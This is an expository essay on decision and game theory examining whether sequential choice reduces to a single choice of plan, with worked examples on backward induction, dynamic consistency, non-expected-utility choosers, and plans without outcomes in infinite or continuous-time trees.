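# Does sequential choice reduce to one-shot choice when horizons are unbounded?

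## What does it mean to turn a sequence of choices into a single choice?

In a sequential decision problem, an agent chooses more than once, and its early choices affect which choices it faces later or what those are worth. Examples include playing chess, treating a patient and saving for old age. Decision theorists and game theorists have two standard ways of describing such problems. In the extensive form, they set out step by step who chooses what, when, and knowing what. In the normal form, they list every complete plan the agent could follow and treat the whole problem as one choice from that list.

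The normal form is convenient because a theory of one choice is simpler than a theory of many. If an agent maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and faces finitely many steps, judging whole plans gives the same answer as judging each step in turn. When there is no last step, the two methods can give different answers.

### A tree with three steps

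Suppose a seller has three days to sell a bicycle. One buyer will offer 3 on the first day, another will offer 5 on the second, and a third will offer 4 on the last. The seller knows this in advance. Each offer lapses at the end of its day, and an unsold bicycle is worth nothing to the seller.

The decision tree for this problem has three nodes, the points at which the seller chooses between selling and waiting. In other trees, chance determines what happens at some nodes. A play is one complete path through the tree, and here there are four: the seller sells on day 1, on day 2, on day 3, or never. In *Lectures on the Theory of Games*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn (2003) used "play" in this sense, for a single contest, because the English word "game" can mean either the rules, as in "the game of checkers", or a contest, as in "five games of checkers".

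A plan, often called a strategy or a policy, specifies an action at every choice node. With two actions at each of three nodes, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sell | sell | sell | sale on day 1 | 3 |
| sell | sell | wait | sale on day 1 | 3 |
| sell | wait | sell | sale on day 1 | 3 |
| sell | wait | wait | sale on day 1 | 3 |
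| wait | sell | sell | sale on day 2 | 5 |
| wait | sell | wait | sale on day 2 | 5 |
| wait | wait | sell | sale on day 3 | 4 |
| wait | wait | wait | no sale | 0 |

This table is the normal form. To solve the problem in this form, the seller finds the largest number in the last column. To solve it in the extensive form, the seller can start from the last day and work back, which is called backward induction. On day 3, selling brings 4 and refusing brings 0, so the seller would sell. On day 2, selling brings 5 and waiting would bring 4, so the seller would sell. On day 1, selling brings 3 and waiting would bring 5, so the seller waits. Both methods lead to a sale on day 2.

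Half the plans in the table differ only in instructions that never take effect, since a seller who sells on day 1 has no use for instructions about day 3. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, concede that a strategy in this sense is not what we would naturally call a plan of action. The unused instructions still matter, because a seller who judged plans only by their payoff from the start would miss mistakes in them. "Wait, sell, sell" and "wait, sell, wait" both pay 5, so they are equally good as whole plans, but the second includes an instruction to turn down 4 and take 0 if day 3 ever comes.

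Plans can still be listed when chance is involved, but each plan's outcome is then a schedule of payoffs, one for each way chance might turn out. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, describe a walker in the Lake District who must decide whether to carry a waterproof. Without it, the walk is worth 20 in dry weather and 5 in rain. With it, the walk is worth 15 in dry weather and 10 in rain. The walker may first buy a newspaper to read the forecast, which takes 1 off every payoff. Consider the plan "buy the paper, and carry the waterproof only if the forecast is for rain". After a forecast of rain, the payoff is 9 if it rains and 14 if it doesn't. After a dry forecast, the payoff is 4 if it rains and 19 if it doesn't. The tree has four choice nodes and therefore sixteen plans, but these produce only six different schedules.

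### Where the two forms came from

Both forms come from game theory, which Kuhn traces to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann and the longer account that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published as a book in 1944. *Trees and Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2005) credits that book with introducing the extensive form, and Kuhn's 1953 paper with generalising it in terms of trees. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed how to reduce a game to a single choice of strategy by each player. Nobody expected people to carry out this reduction in practice. Luce and Raiffa (1957, quoted in Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger) called it "a task defying the patience of man" for any but the simplest game. The reduction appealed to theorists because the normal form of all possible games is fairly simple, so a mathematician who understands it can study every game at once.

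The statistician L. J. Savage applied the same idea to a single decision-maker. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world. His example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg of unknown quality. Breaking the sixth into the bowl might ruin the omelet, and then the cook would have to decide what else to have for breakfast. Savage removed the need for a second decision by replacing the act "break into bowl" with several longer ones, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", so that the cook chooses a whole policy at the start.

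Savage summed up this approach in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to the extreme, it would require a person to choose now, in the smallest detail, a policy for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that nobody can plan even a picnic that way. He proposed applying the principle to small, artificially bounded problems, though he admitted that he had no general rule for drawing the boundaries.

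The reduction also assumes that a plan matters only for its consequences. If so, two trees that offer the same consequences are the same problem. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes the economist Peter Hammond, who called this way of valuing acts an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern decision theory. Hammond thought that its implications for sequential choice could settle many disputes about rational behaviour.

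### Four claims

To say that sequential choice reduces to one-shot choice is to make at least one of four claims:

- Outcome claim: every plan has a definite outcome.
- Step claim: a plan is optimal exactly when each of its steps is.
- Dominance claim: dominance among single choices agrees with dominance among plans.
- Follow-through claim: an agent will carry out the plan it would choose at the start.

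These four claims are different, and each can fail for its own reasons. They are easy to confuse because all four are true in the bicycle example.

The outcome claim comes first because there is no normal form without it. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger break it into three conditions. Some plan must lead to each play, every plan must lead to some play, and no plan may lead to more than one. (With several players, or with chance, one holds the other moves fixed.) They show that a problem has a normal form if and only if all three conditions hold. When an agent acts at every instant of continuous time, the problem has a well-defined tree, but some of the agent's plans do not determine what happens. Such cases are unusual. Their later chapter *Extensive Forms* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2016) describes the properties that a tree needs as rather weak and finds that almost all models in the literature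 have them.

The step claim needs careful wording, since "wait, sell, wait" is optimal from the start but contains a bad step. The careful version is that a plan is optimal from every node exactly when no one-shot deviation, which changes the plan at a single node, improves it at any node. The plan "sell, wait, wait" passes this test on day 1, because changing only its first instruction lowers the payoff from 3 to 0. It fails on day 2, where switching to "sell" would raise the payoff from 0 to 5. Because the plan sells on day 1 and never reaches day 2, the test has to cover unreached nodes to detect this failure.

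Osborne and Rubinstein prove the step claim for games with a finite horizon, and set as an exercise finding a game with an infinite horizon in which it fails. One such game has a single player, who receives 1 for pressing a button at every step forever and 0 otherwise. If the player plans never to press, no single press would gain anything, so the plan passes the test at every node, even though always pressing would yield 1. The outcome claim still holds in this game, because each plan leads to one play and each play has a payoff.

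One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever else happens, and sometimes better. Even in a short tree, a plan can be dominated when none of its steps is. In the Lake District walk, buying the newspaper and then carrying the waterproof whatever the forecast yields 9 in rain and 14 in dry weather. Carrying the waterproof without buying the paper yields 10 and 15, so it dominates. But no step in the worse plan is dominated on its own, because buying the paper can be sensible for a walker who means to use it, and carrying a waterproof can be sensible after either forecast.

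The dominance claim should be about a stronger condition, that each choice dominates its alternatives. Even choices that meet this condition may not add up to a good plan. In the puzzle known as Satan's apple, each of infinitely many slices is worth eating whatever else one eats, but eating all of them is a disaster.

The follow-through claim is about the agent's later conduct, and it can fail in a tree with two steps. Huntley and Troffaes imagine someone who can take scones now or move on to a choice between cake and ice cream. At the start, this person prefers to turn down the scones and have ice cream. Suppose that at the second choice, considered by itself, the same person prefers cake. The original plan had a definite outcome and was the best one available when the person adopted it, but the person will not carry it out without some means of binding, that is, of fixing the later choice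 in advance. The normal form does not show this problem. Osborne and Rubinstein write that the timing structure is "lost", and without that structure the normal form cannot describe an agent who reconsiders.

Agents that maximise expected utility largely avoid this problem in finite trees. Huntley and Troffaes note that the two forms are equivalent for these agents, but that the equivalence can fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility. This is partly because the normal form can express more than the extensive form. Suppose an agent faces two choice nodes, each with actions A and B, and finds exactly two plans acceptable: A at the first node and B at the second, or the reverse. If it marks the acceptable actions node by node, it has to mark both actions at both nodes, which also allows the two plans it meant to rule out, A at both nodes and B at both nodes.

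### Three kinds of horizon

The horizon is the number of steps in the problem. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on artificial agents, distinguishes three cases. A doctor who has time for one test and one treatment has a fixed finite horizon. An agent that must reach some location, in a number of steps it cannot predict, has a finite horizon with no known limit. The module that keeps a legged robot upright has an infinite horizon because it is meant to run forever.

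In the middle case, something other than the agent's good sense has to end every play. A traveller who expects to arrive eventually may also be able to go round in circles forever, and then the tree contains an endless play whether or not any sensible traveller would follow it. Osborne and Rubinstein's definition of a game includes an endless sequence of actions whenever every finite opening of that sequence is possible. An example of the middle case is a project whose sponsor has already fixed a closing date that the workers do not know, with no date too late to be possible. Every play then ends, but there is no upper limit on the number of steps it might take.

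Even chess is hard to classify as finite or infinite. Kuhn counts it as finite because its rules prevent endless repetition. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that, under the official rules as they state them, a position that has occurred three times ends the game only if the player to move declares a draw, so two players who never did so could play forever.

Etessami (2016) explains in the lecture notes *AGTA* that in a finite tree, it is enough to write a payoff at the end of each branch. An infinite play never reaches such an end, so its payoff has to depend on the entire history.

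### The waiting problem

Even a simple problem with an infinite horizon causes difficulties. At each step *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the agent may stop and receive 1 − 1/*n*, or wait and move to step *n* + 1. If it waits forever, it receives 0. We call this the waiting problem.

Stopping at step 1 gives a payoff of 0, step 2 gives 1/2, step 3 gives 2/3, and step 100 gives 0.99. There is no uncertainty, and these numbers already include any loss from delay. Never stopping can also have its own payoff. In *Stopping Rule Problems*, a text on the mathematics of when to stop, the formula for the expected return includes a term for never stopping. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call a tree of the same shape the "infinite centipede", with one play for each stopping time and one endless play.

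The outcome claim holds. A plan says "stop" or "wait" at every step, and its payoff depends only on the first step at which it says "stop", if there is one. But which plan is best? Compare stopping at step *n* with stopping one step later. The gain from the delay is

(1 − 1/(*n* + 1)) − (1 − 1/*n*) = 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)),

which is greater than zero for every *n*. So whatever step the agent plans to stop at, stopping one step later is better. Waiting forever is no improvement, since it pays 0 and stopping at step 2 pays 1/2. Every plan is worse than some other plan, and therefore no plan is best. The optimal value, meaning the least upper bound of what any plan can achieve, is 1. Plans come as close to 1 as one likes, and none reaches it.

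Savage had noticed something similar about single choices. He proved that any finite set of acts contains a best one, assuming only that the agent's preferences rank all acts in a consistent order. Then he asked which income a person would choose if they could have any amount "definitely less than $100,000 per year". No such income is best, because a slightly larger one is always available. He took the example as a warning that infinite sets of acts need "mathematical tact".

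Savage's chooser has infinitely many options at a single step, while the agent in the waiting problem has at most two options at each of infinitely many steps. Together, the examples solve another of Osborne and Rubinstein's exercises. By Kuhn's theorem, every finite game of perfect information has an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is optimal after every history. The exercise is to show that neither a finite horizon nor finitely many actions at each node is enough by itself to guarantee such an equilibrium.

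Spreading the options over time also adds a difficulty that Savage's chooser does not face. Someone who cannot settle on an income has not chosen yet, but in the waiting problem, an agent that cannot settle on when to stop is already acting, because it keeps waiting. At each step it can reason correctly that stopping at the next step would yield more than stopping now, so it waits. If it reasons this way at every step, it never stops and receives 0.

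## When does the reduction hold if the sequence must end?

Backward induction shows why the two forms agree for expected-utility maximisers in finite trees, with a small exception for events of probability zero.

### Backward induction with chance

The bicycle seller faced no uncertainty when working back from the last day. When chance is involved, the agent has one more step, which is to average the values of the branches at each chance node, weighted by their probabilities. In the Lake District walk, suppose the newspaper forecasts rain with probability 0.4. It rains with probability 0.8 after a forecast of rain and 0.2 after a dry forecast, so the overall probability of rain is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

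The walker starts with the choices that come after the forecast. If the forecast is for rain, carrying the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10 and leaving it behind is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 19 = 7, so the walker carries it. If the forecast is dry, carrying it is worth 13 and leaving it behind is worth 16, so the walker leaves it. Buying the paper is therefore worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 16 = 13.6. Without the paper, the better option is to leave the waterproof at home, which is worth 13.4, so the walker buys the paper.

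The normal form leads to the same plan:

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| no paper, carry the waterproof | 12.8 |
| no paper, leave it | 13.4 |
| buy the paper, carry it whatever the forecast | 11.8 |
| buy the paper, leave it whatever the forecast | 12.4 |
| buy the paper, carry it only if the forecast is for rain | 13.6 |
| buy the paper, carry it only if the forecast is dry | 10.6 |

The agreement comes from a property of averages that Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, writes out as an equation. If a chance node has possible events *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, the expected utility of a plan from that node is

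*P*(*A*₁)*V*₁ + *P*(*A*₂)*V*₂ + …,

where *V*₁ is the expected utility of the part of the plan that applies once *A*₁ has happened, with probabilities updated by Bayes' rule. *V*₁ depends only on the instructions for that branch, and no instruction can change the weight *P*(*A*₁). Improving one part therefore always improves the whole. A walker who left the waterproof at home despite a forecast of rain would lose 3 on that branch and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on the plan, which is the difference between 13.6 and 12.4 in the table.

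Mathematical induction extends this to any finite tree. At the final choices, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. One step earlier, the agent knows what each branch is worth if it continues in the best way, so it can pick the highest value at a choice or take the average at a chance event. Repeating this step reaches the start of the tree. The proof needs finitely many options at each choice, so that one of them is best, and it needs final choices to begin from, which a tree with no last step lacks.

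*Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012) illustrates the exception for probability zero with a small tree. After an event of probability zero, the agent would choose between options worth 1.2 and 1. The other branch, which is certain to happen, is worth 1.2. Both plans therefore have an expected utility of 1.2 from the start, even though one would mistakenly choose the option worth 1. Theorists usually avoid the problem by removing branches of probability zero from the tree.

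### Hammond's argument for expected utility

So far, expected utility has been the assumption and agreement the result. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, reversed the direction. He placed requirements on behaviour in decision trees and derived expected utility from them. The argument concerns a "behaviour norm", a rule that marks at least one action as acceptable at every choice node. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, states three premises:

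- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every logically possible finite tree.
- Consistency: the norm marks the same actions at a node whether that node sits inside a larger tree or begins a tree of its own.
- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same probability distributions over consequences available, the norm leads to the same choice among those distributions in both.

Suppose a decision tree gives the agent lottery *r* with probability 1 − α and a choice between lotteries *p* and *q* with probability α. Consistency requires the agent to choose at the choice node as it would if *p* and *q* were the whole problem. At the start of the tree, choosing between *p* and *q* amounts to choosing between the mixtures α*p* + (1 − α)*r* and α*q* + (1 − α)*r*. Consequentialism requires the agent to choose the same way when offered these mixtures directly. It therefore prefers *p* to *q* exactly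 when it prefers the first mixture to the second, which is the independence condition.

A similar construction produces a ranking. Instead of choosing from *p*, *q* and *r* together, the agent either takes *r* or moves on to a choice between *p* and *q*. If *p* is acceptable from the full menu, it must also be acceptable from the smaller one, and anything else acceptable from the smaller menu must be acceptable from the full one. When choices from all menus meet both conditions, they maximise a complete and transitive ranking, which covers every pair of options and has no cycles.

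These three premises don't guarantee that an agent maximises expected utility. An agent might care first about the probability of the best outcome and use the probability of the second-best only to break ties. This agent would satisfy all three premises, but no utility function could represent its preferences. Hammond excludes such agents with a fourth premise, continuity, which prevents acceptable choices from changing abruptly as probabilities vary. An agent that satisfies all four premises must maximise expected utility.

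Hammond describes consistency as "almost tautological", since an agent that has reached a node faces only what remains of the tree. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, adds that dynamic consistency holds by construction if one counts only what the agent does at each node and ignores its earlier intentions. That is a fair way to describe behaviour, but it gives no reason for an agent to disregard its earlier intentions, and critics of the argument think an agent sometimes shouldn't.

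### Subtree perfectness

Huntley and Troffaes approach the question from the normal form. An agent can solve a whole tree and look at what the solution prescribes from some later node onwards, or it can solve only the subtree that starts at that node. A method of solving trees is "subtree perfect" if both procedures give the same result at every node that the solution reaches. The person who planned to have ice cream but would choose cake at the second choice violates this condition.

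Their main theorem covers any rule that chooses among plans by comparing schedules of payoffs, and it assumes neither probabilities nor utilities. Such a rule is subtree perfect if and only if it has three properties. The first is that it ranks all schedules completely and transitively. The second is a form of independence, which requires that if some plans differ only in what happens after an event, the agent chooses among them as it would on learning that the event had occurred. The third, a technical condition, is that two schedules which agree throughout an event are equally good given that event.

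For these rules, the two forms agree if and only if the rule is subtree perfect. Agreement means that some subtree perfect way of marking actions node by node allows exactly the plans that the rule selects. In their 2012 paper, Huntley and Troffaes tested many rules from the literature and found that almost none except expected utility is subtree perfect in every tree.

Backward induction can nevertheless find the right plans for some rules that fail it. Consider an agent that rejects an option only when another option dominates it. At the first node, it can take *Z* or move on to a choice between *X* and *Y*:

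| Option | Payoff in rain | Payoff in dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| *X* | 2 | 5 |
| *Y* | 6 | 1 |
| *Z* | 3 | 6 |

*Z* dominates *X*, and no other option dominates another, so solving the whole tree leaves *Y* and *Z*. At the second node alone, the agent would keep both *X* and *Y*, so the rule is not subtree perfect. But backward induction also leaves *Y* and *Z*, because it keeps *X* and *Y* at the second node, compares them with *Z* at the first, and then drops *X*. It needs only the weaker guarantee that no plan worth keeping in the whole tree is dropped at an earlier stage of the calculation. Rules that use several probability distributions instead of one can also have this property, which makes backward induction useful for large trees even where the two forms disagree.

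### A game show with two choices

Suppose a contestant has a 25% chance of reaching the final of a game show and otherwise goes home with nothing. In the final, the contestant can take 30 or a gamble that pays 40 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Before the draw for the final, the host offers a contract that requires the contestant to gamble in the final and gives the host 1 out of any winnings.

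This contestant values a chance of a prize by multiplying the prize by a weight. For probabilities up to 0.25, the weight equals the probability. Certainty has a weight of 1, but a probability of 0.8 has a weight of 0.7. In the final, the gamble is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the contestant prefers the sure 30. Before the draw, a plan to take the 30 gives a 25% chance of 30, worth 7.5, and a plan to gamble gives a 20% chance of 40, worth 8, so the contestant prefers the plan to gamble.

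No utility function can reproduce this reversal. If going home with nothing has utility 0, an expected-utility maximiser compares *u*(30) with 0.8*u*(40) in the final. Before the draw, the maximiser compares 0.25*u*(30) with 0.2*u*(40), which are the same two numbers divided by four. The contestant's preferences violate independence in the way the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953.

What happens next depends on how the contestant handles the expected change of mind. A myopic chooser ignores it. A sophisticated chooser predicts it and picks the best plan that later choices will carry out, an idea that goes back to a 1956 paper by the economist Robert Strotz. A resolute chooser, as the philosopher Edward McClennen described in a 1990 book, adopts the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it.

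| Chooser | Before the draw | In the final | Prospect at the start | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| myopic | declines the contract | takes 30 | 25% chance of 30 | 7.5 |
| sophisticated | signs the contract | has to gamble | 20% chance of 39 | 7.8 |
| resolute | declines the contract | gambles | 20% chance of 40 | 8 |

The sophisticated chooser has picked a dominated plan. Declining the contract and gambling in the final would pay 40 whenever the contract pays 39, and both pay nothing otherwise. The chooser knows this but expects to take the 30 in the final without the contract, and so pays to remove that choice. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay for this contract.

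Aversion to unknown probabilities can have the same effect as odd attitudes to probability. In Jaffray's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A bet on black if a fair coin lands heads, and on yellow if it lands tails, wins with probability exactly 1/3, because the coin cancels out the unknown mixture. Once the coin has landed, the agent faces a bet on one colour of unknown frequency and would rather bet on red. A sophisticated agent foresees this and settles for a version of the coin-based bet that pays slightly less whatever happens.

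### What should the contestant do?

One reply is that the contestant should change their preferences. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, recalls that Savage reported preferences of Allais's kind and treated them as an error once he realised that they violated independence. Savage compared the error to that of a car buyer who adds a radio for $93.85 because the amount seems small beside the price of the car, but who would never pay that much for a radio after buying the car. The comparison is persuasive for someone who, on reflection, is embarrassed by their preferences, but less so for a contestant who understands the arithmetic and still values certainty.

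McClennen leaves the preferences unchanged and has the agent coordinate its choices over time. The resolute contestant gets the best prospect in the table without paying a fee. But in the final, the contestant would rather have the 30 and no longer gains anything from having planned to gamble. Jaffray calls this the question of psychological feasibility, and compares the agent at different nodes to separate selves that need a reason to cooperate. A later section covers what agents can do when they cannot bind themselves.

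Jaffray also asks how little cooperation would be enough. Suppose each self promises to take only actions that belong to at least one undominated plan. This prevents the agent from paying a fee to return to a position it has already been in, and from paying to avoid information. The resulting plan can still be dominated, because it can combine actions from different undominated plans, and Jaffray constructs a finite tree in which this happens. A stronger procedure works backwards and keeps only complete continuations of undominated plans, so the agent cannot mix pieces of incompatible plans.

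The economist Mark Machina reaches the same result as resolute choice without requiring willpower. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he rejects consequentialism, by which he means the view that a choice at a node should depend only on what lies ahead. (This is closer to what Hammond calls the consistency premise.) On Machina's account, a contestant in the final has already borne a 75% risk of going home with nothing and still counts that risk when choosing. The contestant is therefore still comparing a 25% chance of 30 with a 20% chance of 40, and actually prefers to gamble.

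The drawback of this reply is that branches which can no longer happen affect what the agent should do. Two contestants in identical finals might have to choose differently because one of them faced worse odds in the draw. Backward induction also stops working, since nobody can solve the final without knowing the rest of the tree. Hammond instead argues that if a past risk or a past resolution matters, it belongs in the description of the consequences. Going home with nothing after refusing 30 may be worse than going home with nothing after an unlucky draw. But once the description includes such differences, the final and the one-shot lottery no longer offer the same consequences, so consequentialism cannot require the same choice in both. Hammond accepts that with a broad enough notion of consequence, the premise becomes a tautology. The dispute is then about which differences may count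 as consequences, which can't be determined from the theorem.

A compromise is also possible if we give up the unrestricted domain. In *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, Sarin and Wakker (1998) looked for ways to keep dynamic consistency and consequentialism without expected utility. Agents that use a set of probability distributions can satisfy both under suitable conditions. Agents that reweight probabilities, as the contestant does, can satisfy both only if they depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

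The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld object to the complete ranking rather than to independence. An agent may be unable to compare two options, perhaps because it cannot settle on a single probability for rain. They also deny that an agent at the first node can choose a whole plan, since the later choice is not yet under its control. Huntley and Troffaes, following Seidenfeld, note that only the agent's own resolve holds it to a policy it could revise along the way.

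An agent whose ranking has gaps can end up with a dominated option. In the rain example, it might turn down *Z* with *Y* in mind and then take *X*, which *Z* dominates. Seidenfeld proposes that the agent work backwards and, where several later options are acceptable, treat its eventual pick as a chance event about which it knows nothing. The agent can then see at the first node that it might end up with *X*, but it may still decline *Z* because it might also end up with *Y*. To rule out *X* for certain, it would have to remember at the second node that it had turned down *Z*, and its choice would then depend on the past, as it does in Machina's account.

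Anthony DiGiovanni makes a related objection in a comment on Grilo (2026), a summary of Hammond's theorem. DiGiovanni argues that the theorem shows only that a complete ranking can represent an agent's behaviour, not that the agent should have such a ranking in mind when it deliberates. The objection holds for any single pair of options, since an agent that marks both as acceptable might find them equally good or might be unable to compare them. But choices across many menus can show the difference, as they do with *X*, *Y* and *Z*. If *X* and *Y* were equally good, and *Y* and *Z* were too, then *Z* could not be better than *X*.

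### Dominance when information arrives along the way

An agent that responds sensibly to new information can look foolish to an observer who sees only its actions. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a chief executive who can invest in a project over two rounds at a cost of 1 per round. A completed project returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing otherwise.

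| Conditions | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose the executive invests and then pulls back. Not investing would have been better whether conditions were good or bad, so de Oliveira and Lamba call this sequence of actions "apparently dominated". The critic compares sequences of actions, but the executive had to choose between plans, and a good plan can lead to this sequence. Suppose the executive at first gives good conditions a probability of 3/4 and will learn the truth before the second round. The plan "invest, and continue only if conditions are good" then has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, compared with 1 for investing twice regardless and 0 for never investing.

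A fair criticism must offer advice that the executive could have followed. The executive can't follow "Don't invest if you are going to pull back", because the bad news that will prompt the withdrawal isn't yet known. De Oliveira and Lamba therefore require a deviation rule to be "adapted", meaning that its recommendations up to any time may depend only on the actions the agent would originally have taken up to that time. A rule against making the first investment must also apply when the executive would have gone on to invest twice, which gives up a profit of 2 in good conditions.

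A sequence of actions is "truly dominated" if some adapted rule, possibly randomised, improves on it in every state of the world and never makes any other sequence worse in any state. The main theorem is that a sequence is truly dominated exactly when no combination of prior beliefs and incoming information could lead an expected-utility maximiser to choose it. The theorem applies when there are finitely many periods and the information does not depend on the agent's actions.

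A second example from the same paper shows that the test can rule out a choice. A firm bets on one of two technologies, earning 5 if it picks the right one and 3 if it picks the wrong one. If it waits a period before betting, its payoff shrinks by a factor δ. Waiting brings at most 5δ, while tossing a coin and betting at once has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, so no information can justify waiting when δ is below 4/5. At δ = 0.9, waiting makes sense for a firm that starts with even odds and will learn which technology is right before it bets, since its expected payoff is then 4.5. The rule "bet now on whatever you would choose after waiting" is not adapted, because it depends on information the firm does not yet have.

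Observers can test more when they see many agents. De Oliveira and Lamba calculate that at most two-thirds of firms facing the investment problem can rationally invest and then withdraw, because each withdrawal costs 1 and each completed project earns at most 2. If more than two-thirds withdrew, firms would lose money on average and do better never to invest.

### Games with several players

Whether a game has the same solution in extensive and normal form depends on the solution concept and on which normal form one uses. The reduced normal form merges plans that differ only at nodes they themselves prevent the player from reaching. According to *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form* (Battigalli 2023, revised 2026), Nash equilibrium and the repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies give essentially the same answers after this merger. Sequential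 equilibrium, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium and versions of rationalizability designed for sequential games do not. Battigalli's example uses the cognitive hierarchy model, in which the simplest players act at random and more sophisticated ones respond to the players below them. The first player can stop, which gives both players 2, or pass to a partner who faces two binary choices in a row. Both players receive 7 if the partner makes both choices correctly and nothing otherwise. A random partner succeeds with probability 1/4, so passing is worth 7/4 and the first player should stop. If the partner's two choices are merged into a single choice among three plans, a random partner succeeds with probability 1/3, so passing is worth 7/3 and the first player should pass. Battigalli concludes that we should not presume people will play two such games the same way unless a theory of play implies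 it.

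## Does a plan that never ends have an outcome?

In a finite tree, we find a plan's outcome by following its instructions until the agent reaches a final node. If chance also moves, we multiply the probabilities along the path to each final node to get the probability of reaching it. These probabilities add up to 1, so the plan yields exactly one probability distribution over outcomes.

In an endless tree, following a plan this way may never finish, so the outcome claim needs a different argument. Whether that argument works depends mainly on whether there is always a next step.

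### Endless plays in discrete time

Suppose the steps are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and nothing is left to chance. The plan fixes the action at step 1, which determines the node at step 2, where the plan again fixes the action. Continuing in this way settles the first *n* actions for any number *n*. Two endless sequences that agree on the first *n* actions for every *n* are the same sequence, so the plan determines exactly one endless sequence of actions, even though the agent never reaches a final node.

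That sequence also has to belong to the tree. It does under Osborne and Rubinstein's rule, which includes an infinite sequence if all its finite initial segments are in the tree. *Specifying Nodes as Sets of Choices* (Streufert 2015) restates this rule. Without such a rule, a tree could have a branch for stopping at each step but omit the branch on which the agent never stops. The plan "always wait" would then have no outcome, although the agent could carry out every one of its instructions.

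Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger avoid the need for a final node by treating plays as outcomes. They start with the set of all plays and define a node as the set of plays still possible when the agent gets there. In their infinite centipede, they label each play by its stopping step, with ∞ for never stopping. The node at step 3 is the set {3, 4, 5, …, ∞}. Stopping there leaves only 3, while waiting leaves {4, 5, …, ∞}. An agent that always waits eventually rules out every finite stopping step, so only ∞ remains possible throughout. Adding a final node that contains only ∞ does not change which plays exist.

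On this approach, a plan leads to a play if, at every choice node along the play, the play follows the action that the plan prescribes. Because this definition checks complete plays instead of building them one step at a time, it applies even in trees where a node has no next node. But it does not guarantee that a plan leads to exactly one play, and in some trees a plan can lead to none or infinitely many.

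### Why there has to be a next step

In discrete trees, the guarantee comes from a condition that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger state in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* (2015): nodes have immediate successors. Whatever the agent does at a node, either a particular node comes next or the play ends.

In their 2005 paper, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove for a wider class of trees that every plan leads to exactly one play if and only if the tree meets two conditions. First, any collection of nodes along a single play must have an earliest member. Second, a node that comes after an endless run of earlier nodes must contain every play that the run has left open, so that no possibility drops out without a choice. Under these conditions, a plan also leads to exactly one play from any later point in the tree, which matters for judging instructions at nodes that the plan itself never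 reaches. The conditions concern only the shape of the tree, so the result holds regardless of who moves at which node or what the players know.

One of their examples, restated here with clock times, shows what can go wrong without an immediate successor, even when there is no continuum of decisions. At noon, an agent either quits or continues. If it continues, it can stop at 1 minute past noon, at 1/2 minute past, at 1/3 minute past, and so on. None of these moments is the first, because there is always an earlier one. Now consider the plan "continue at noon, and stop at every later opportunity". The agent cannot stop at 1/10 of a minute past noon, because it would already have stopped at 1/11. The same reasoning rules out every other moment. The agent also cannot carry on past all of them, since that would violate the plan. So no play is consistent with the plan, even though it specifies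 an action at every node.

A large number of steps does not by itself prevent a plan from having a unique outcome. In a game by Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart, players exchange messages for infinitely many rounds and can still act afterwards, so plays are longer than in the waiting problem. But every node still has a next node, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger confirm that every plan has a unique outcome.

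### Continuous time

In continuous time there is no next moment, since between any two moments there is always another. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 at every instant from time 0 onwards. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give a rule that leads to no play at all:

- At time 0, choose 1.
- At any later time, choose 0 if every earlier choice was 1. Otherwise, choose 1.

This rule causes no problem in discrete time, where the agent chooses 1, then 0, then 1 forever. In continuous time, the agent would have to choose 0 only at the first moment after time 0, and no such moment exists.

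To see that no other play works, suppose first that the agent always chooses 1. Then at time 5 every earlier choice was 1, so it should have chosen 0. Suppose instead that it sometimes chooses 0, and let *t*\* be the greatest lower bound of the times when it does. If *t*\* is above zero, the agent has chosen only 1 before *t*\*/2, so it should choose 0 at *t*\*/2, but it never chooses 0 before *t*\*. If *t*\* is zero, the agent chooses 0 at times arbitrarily close to the start. Every later time then has a 0 before it, so the agent should choose 1 at all of them, which contradicts the assumption that it sometimes chooses 0.

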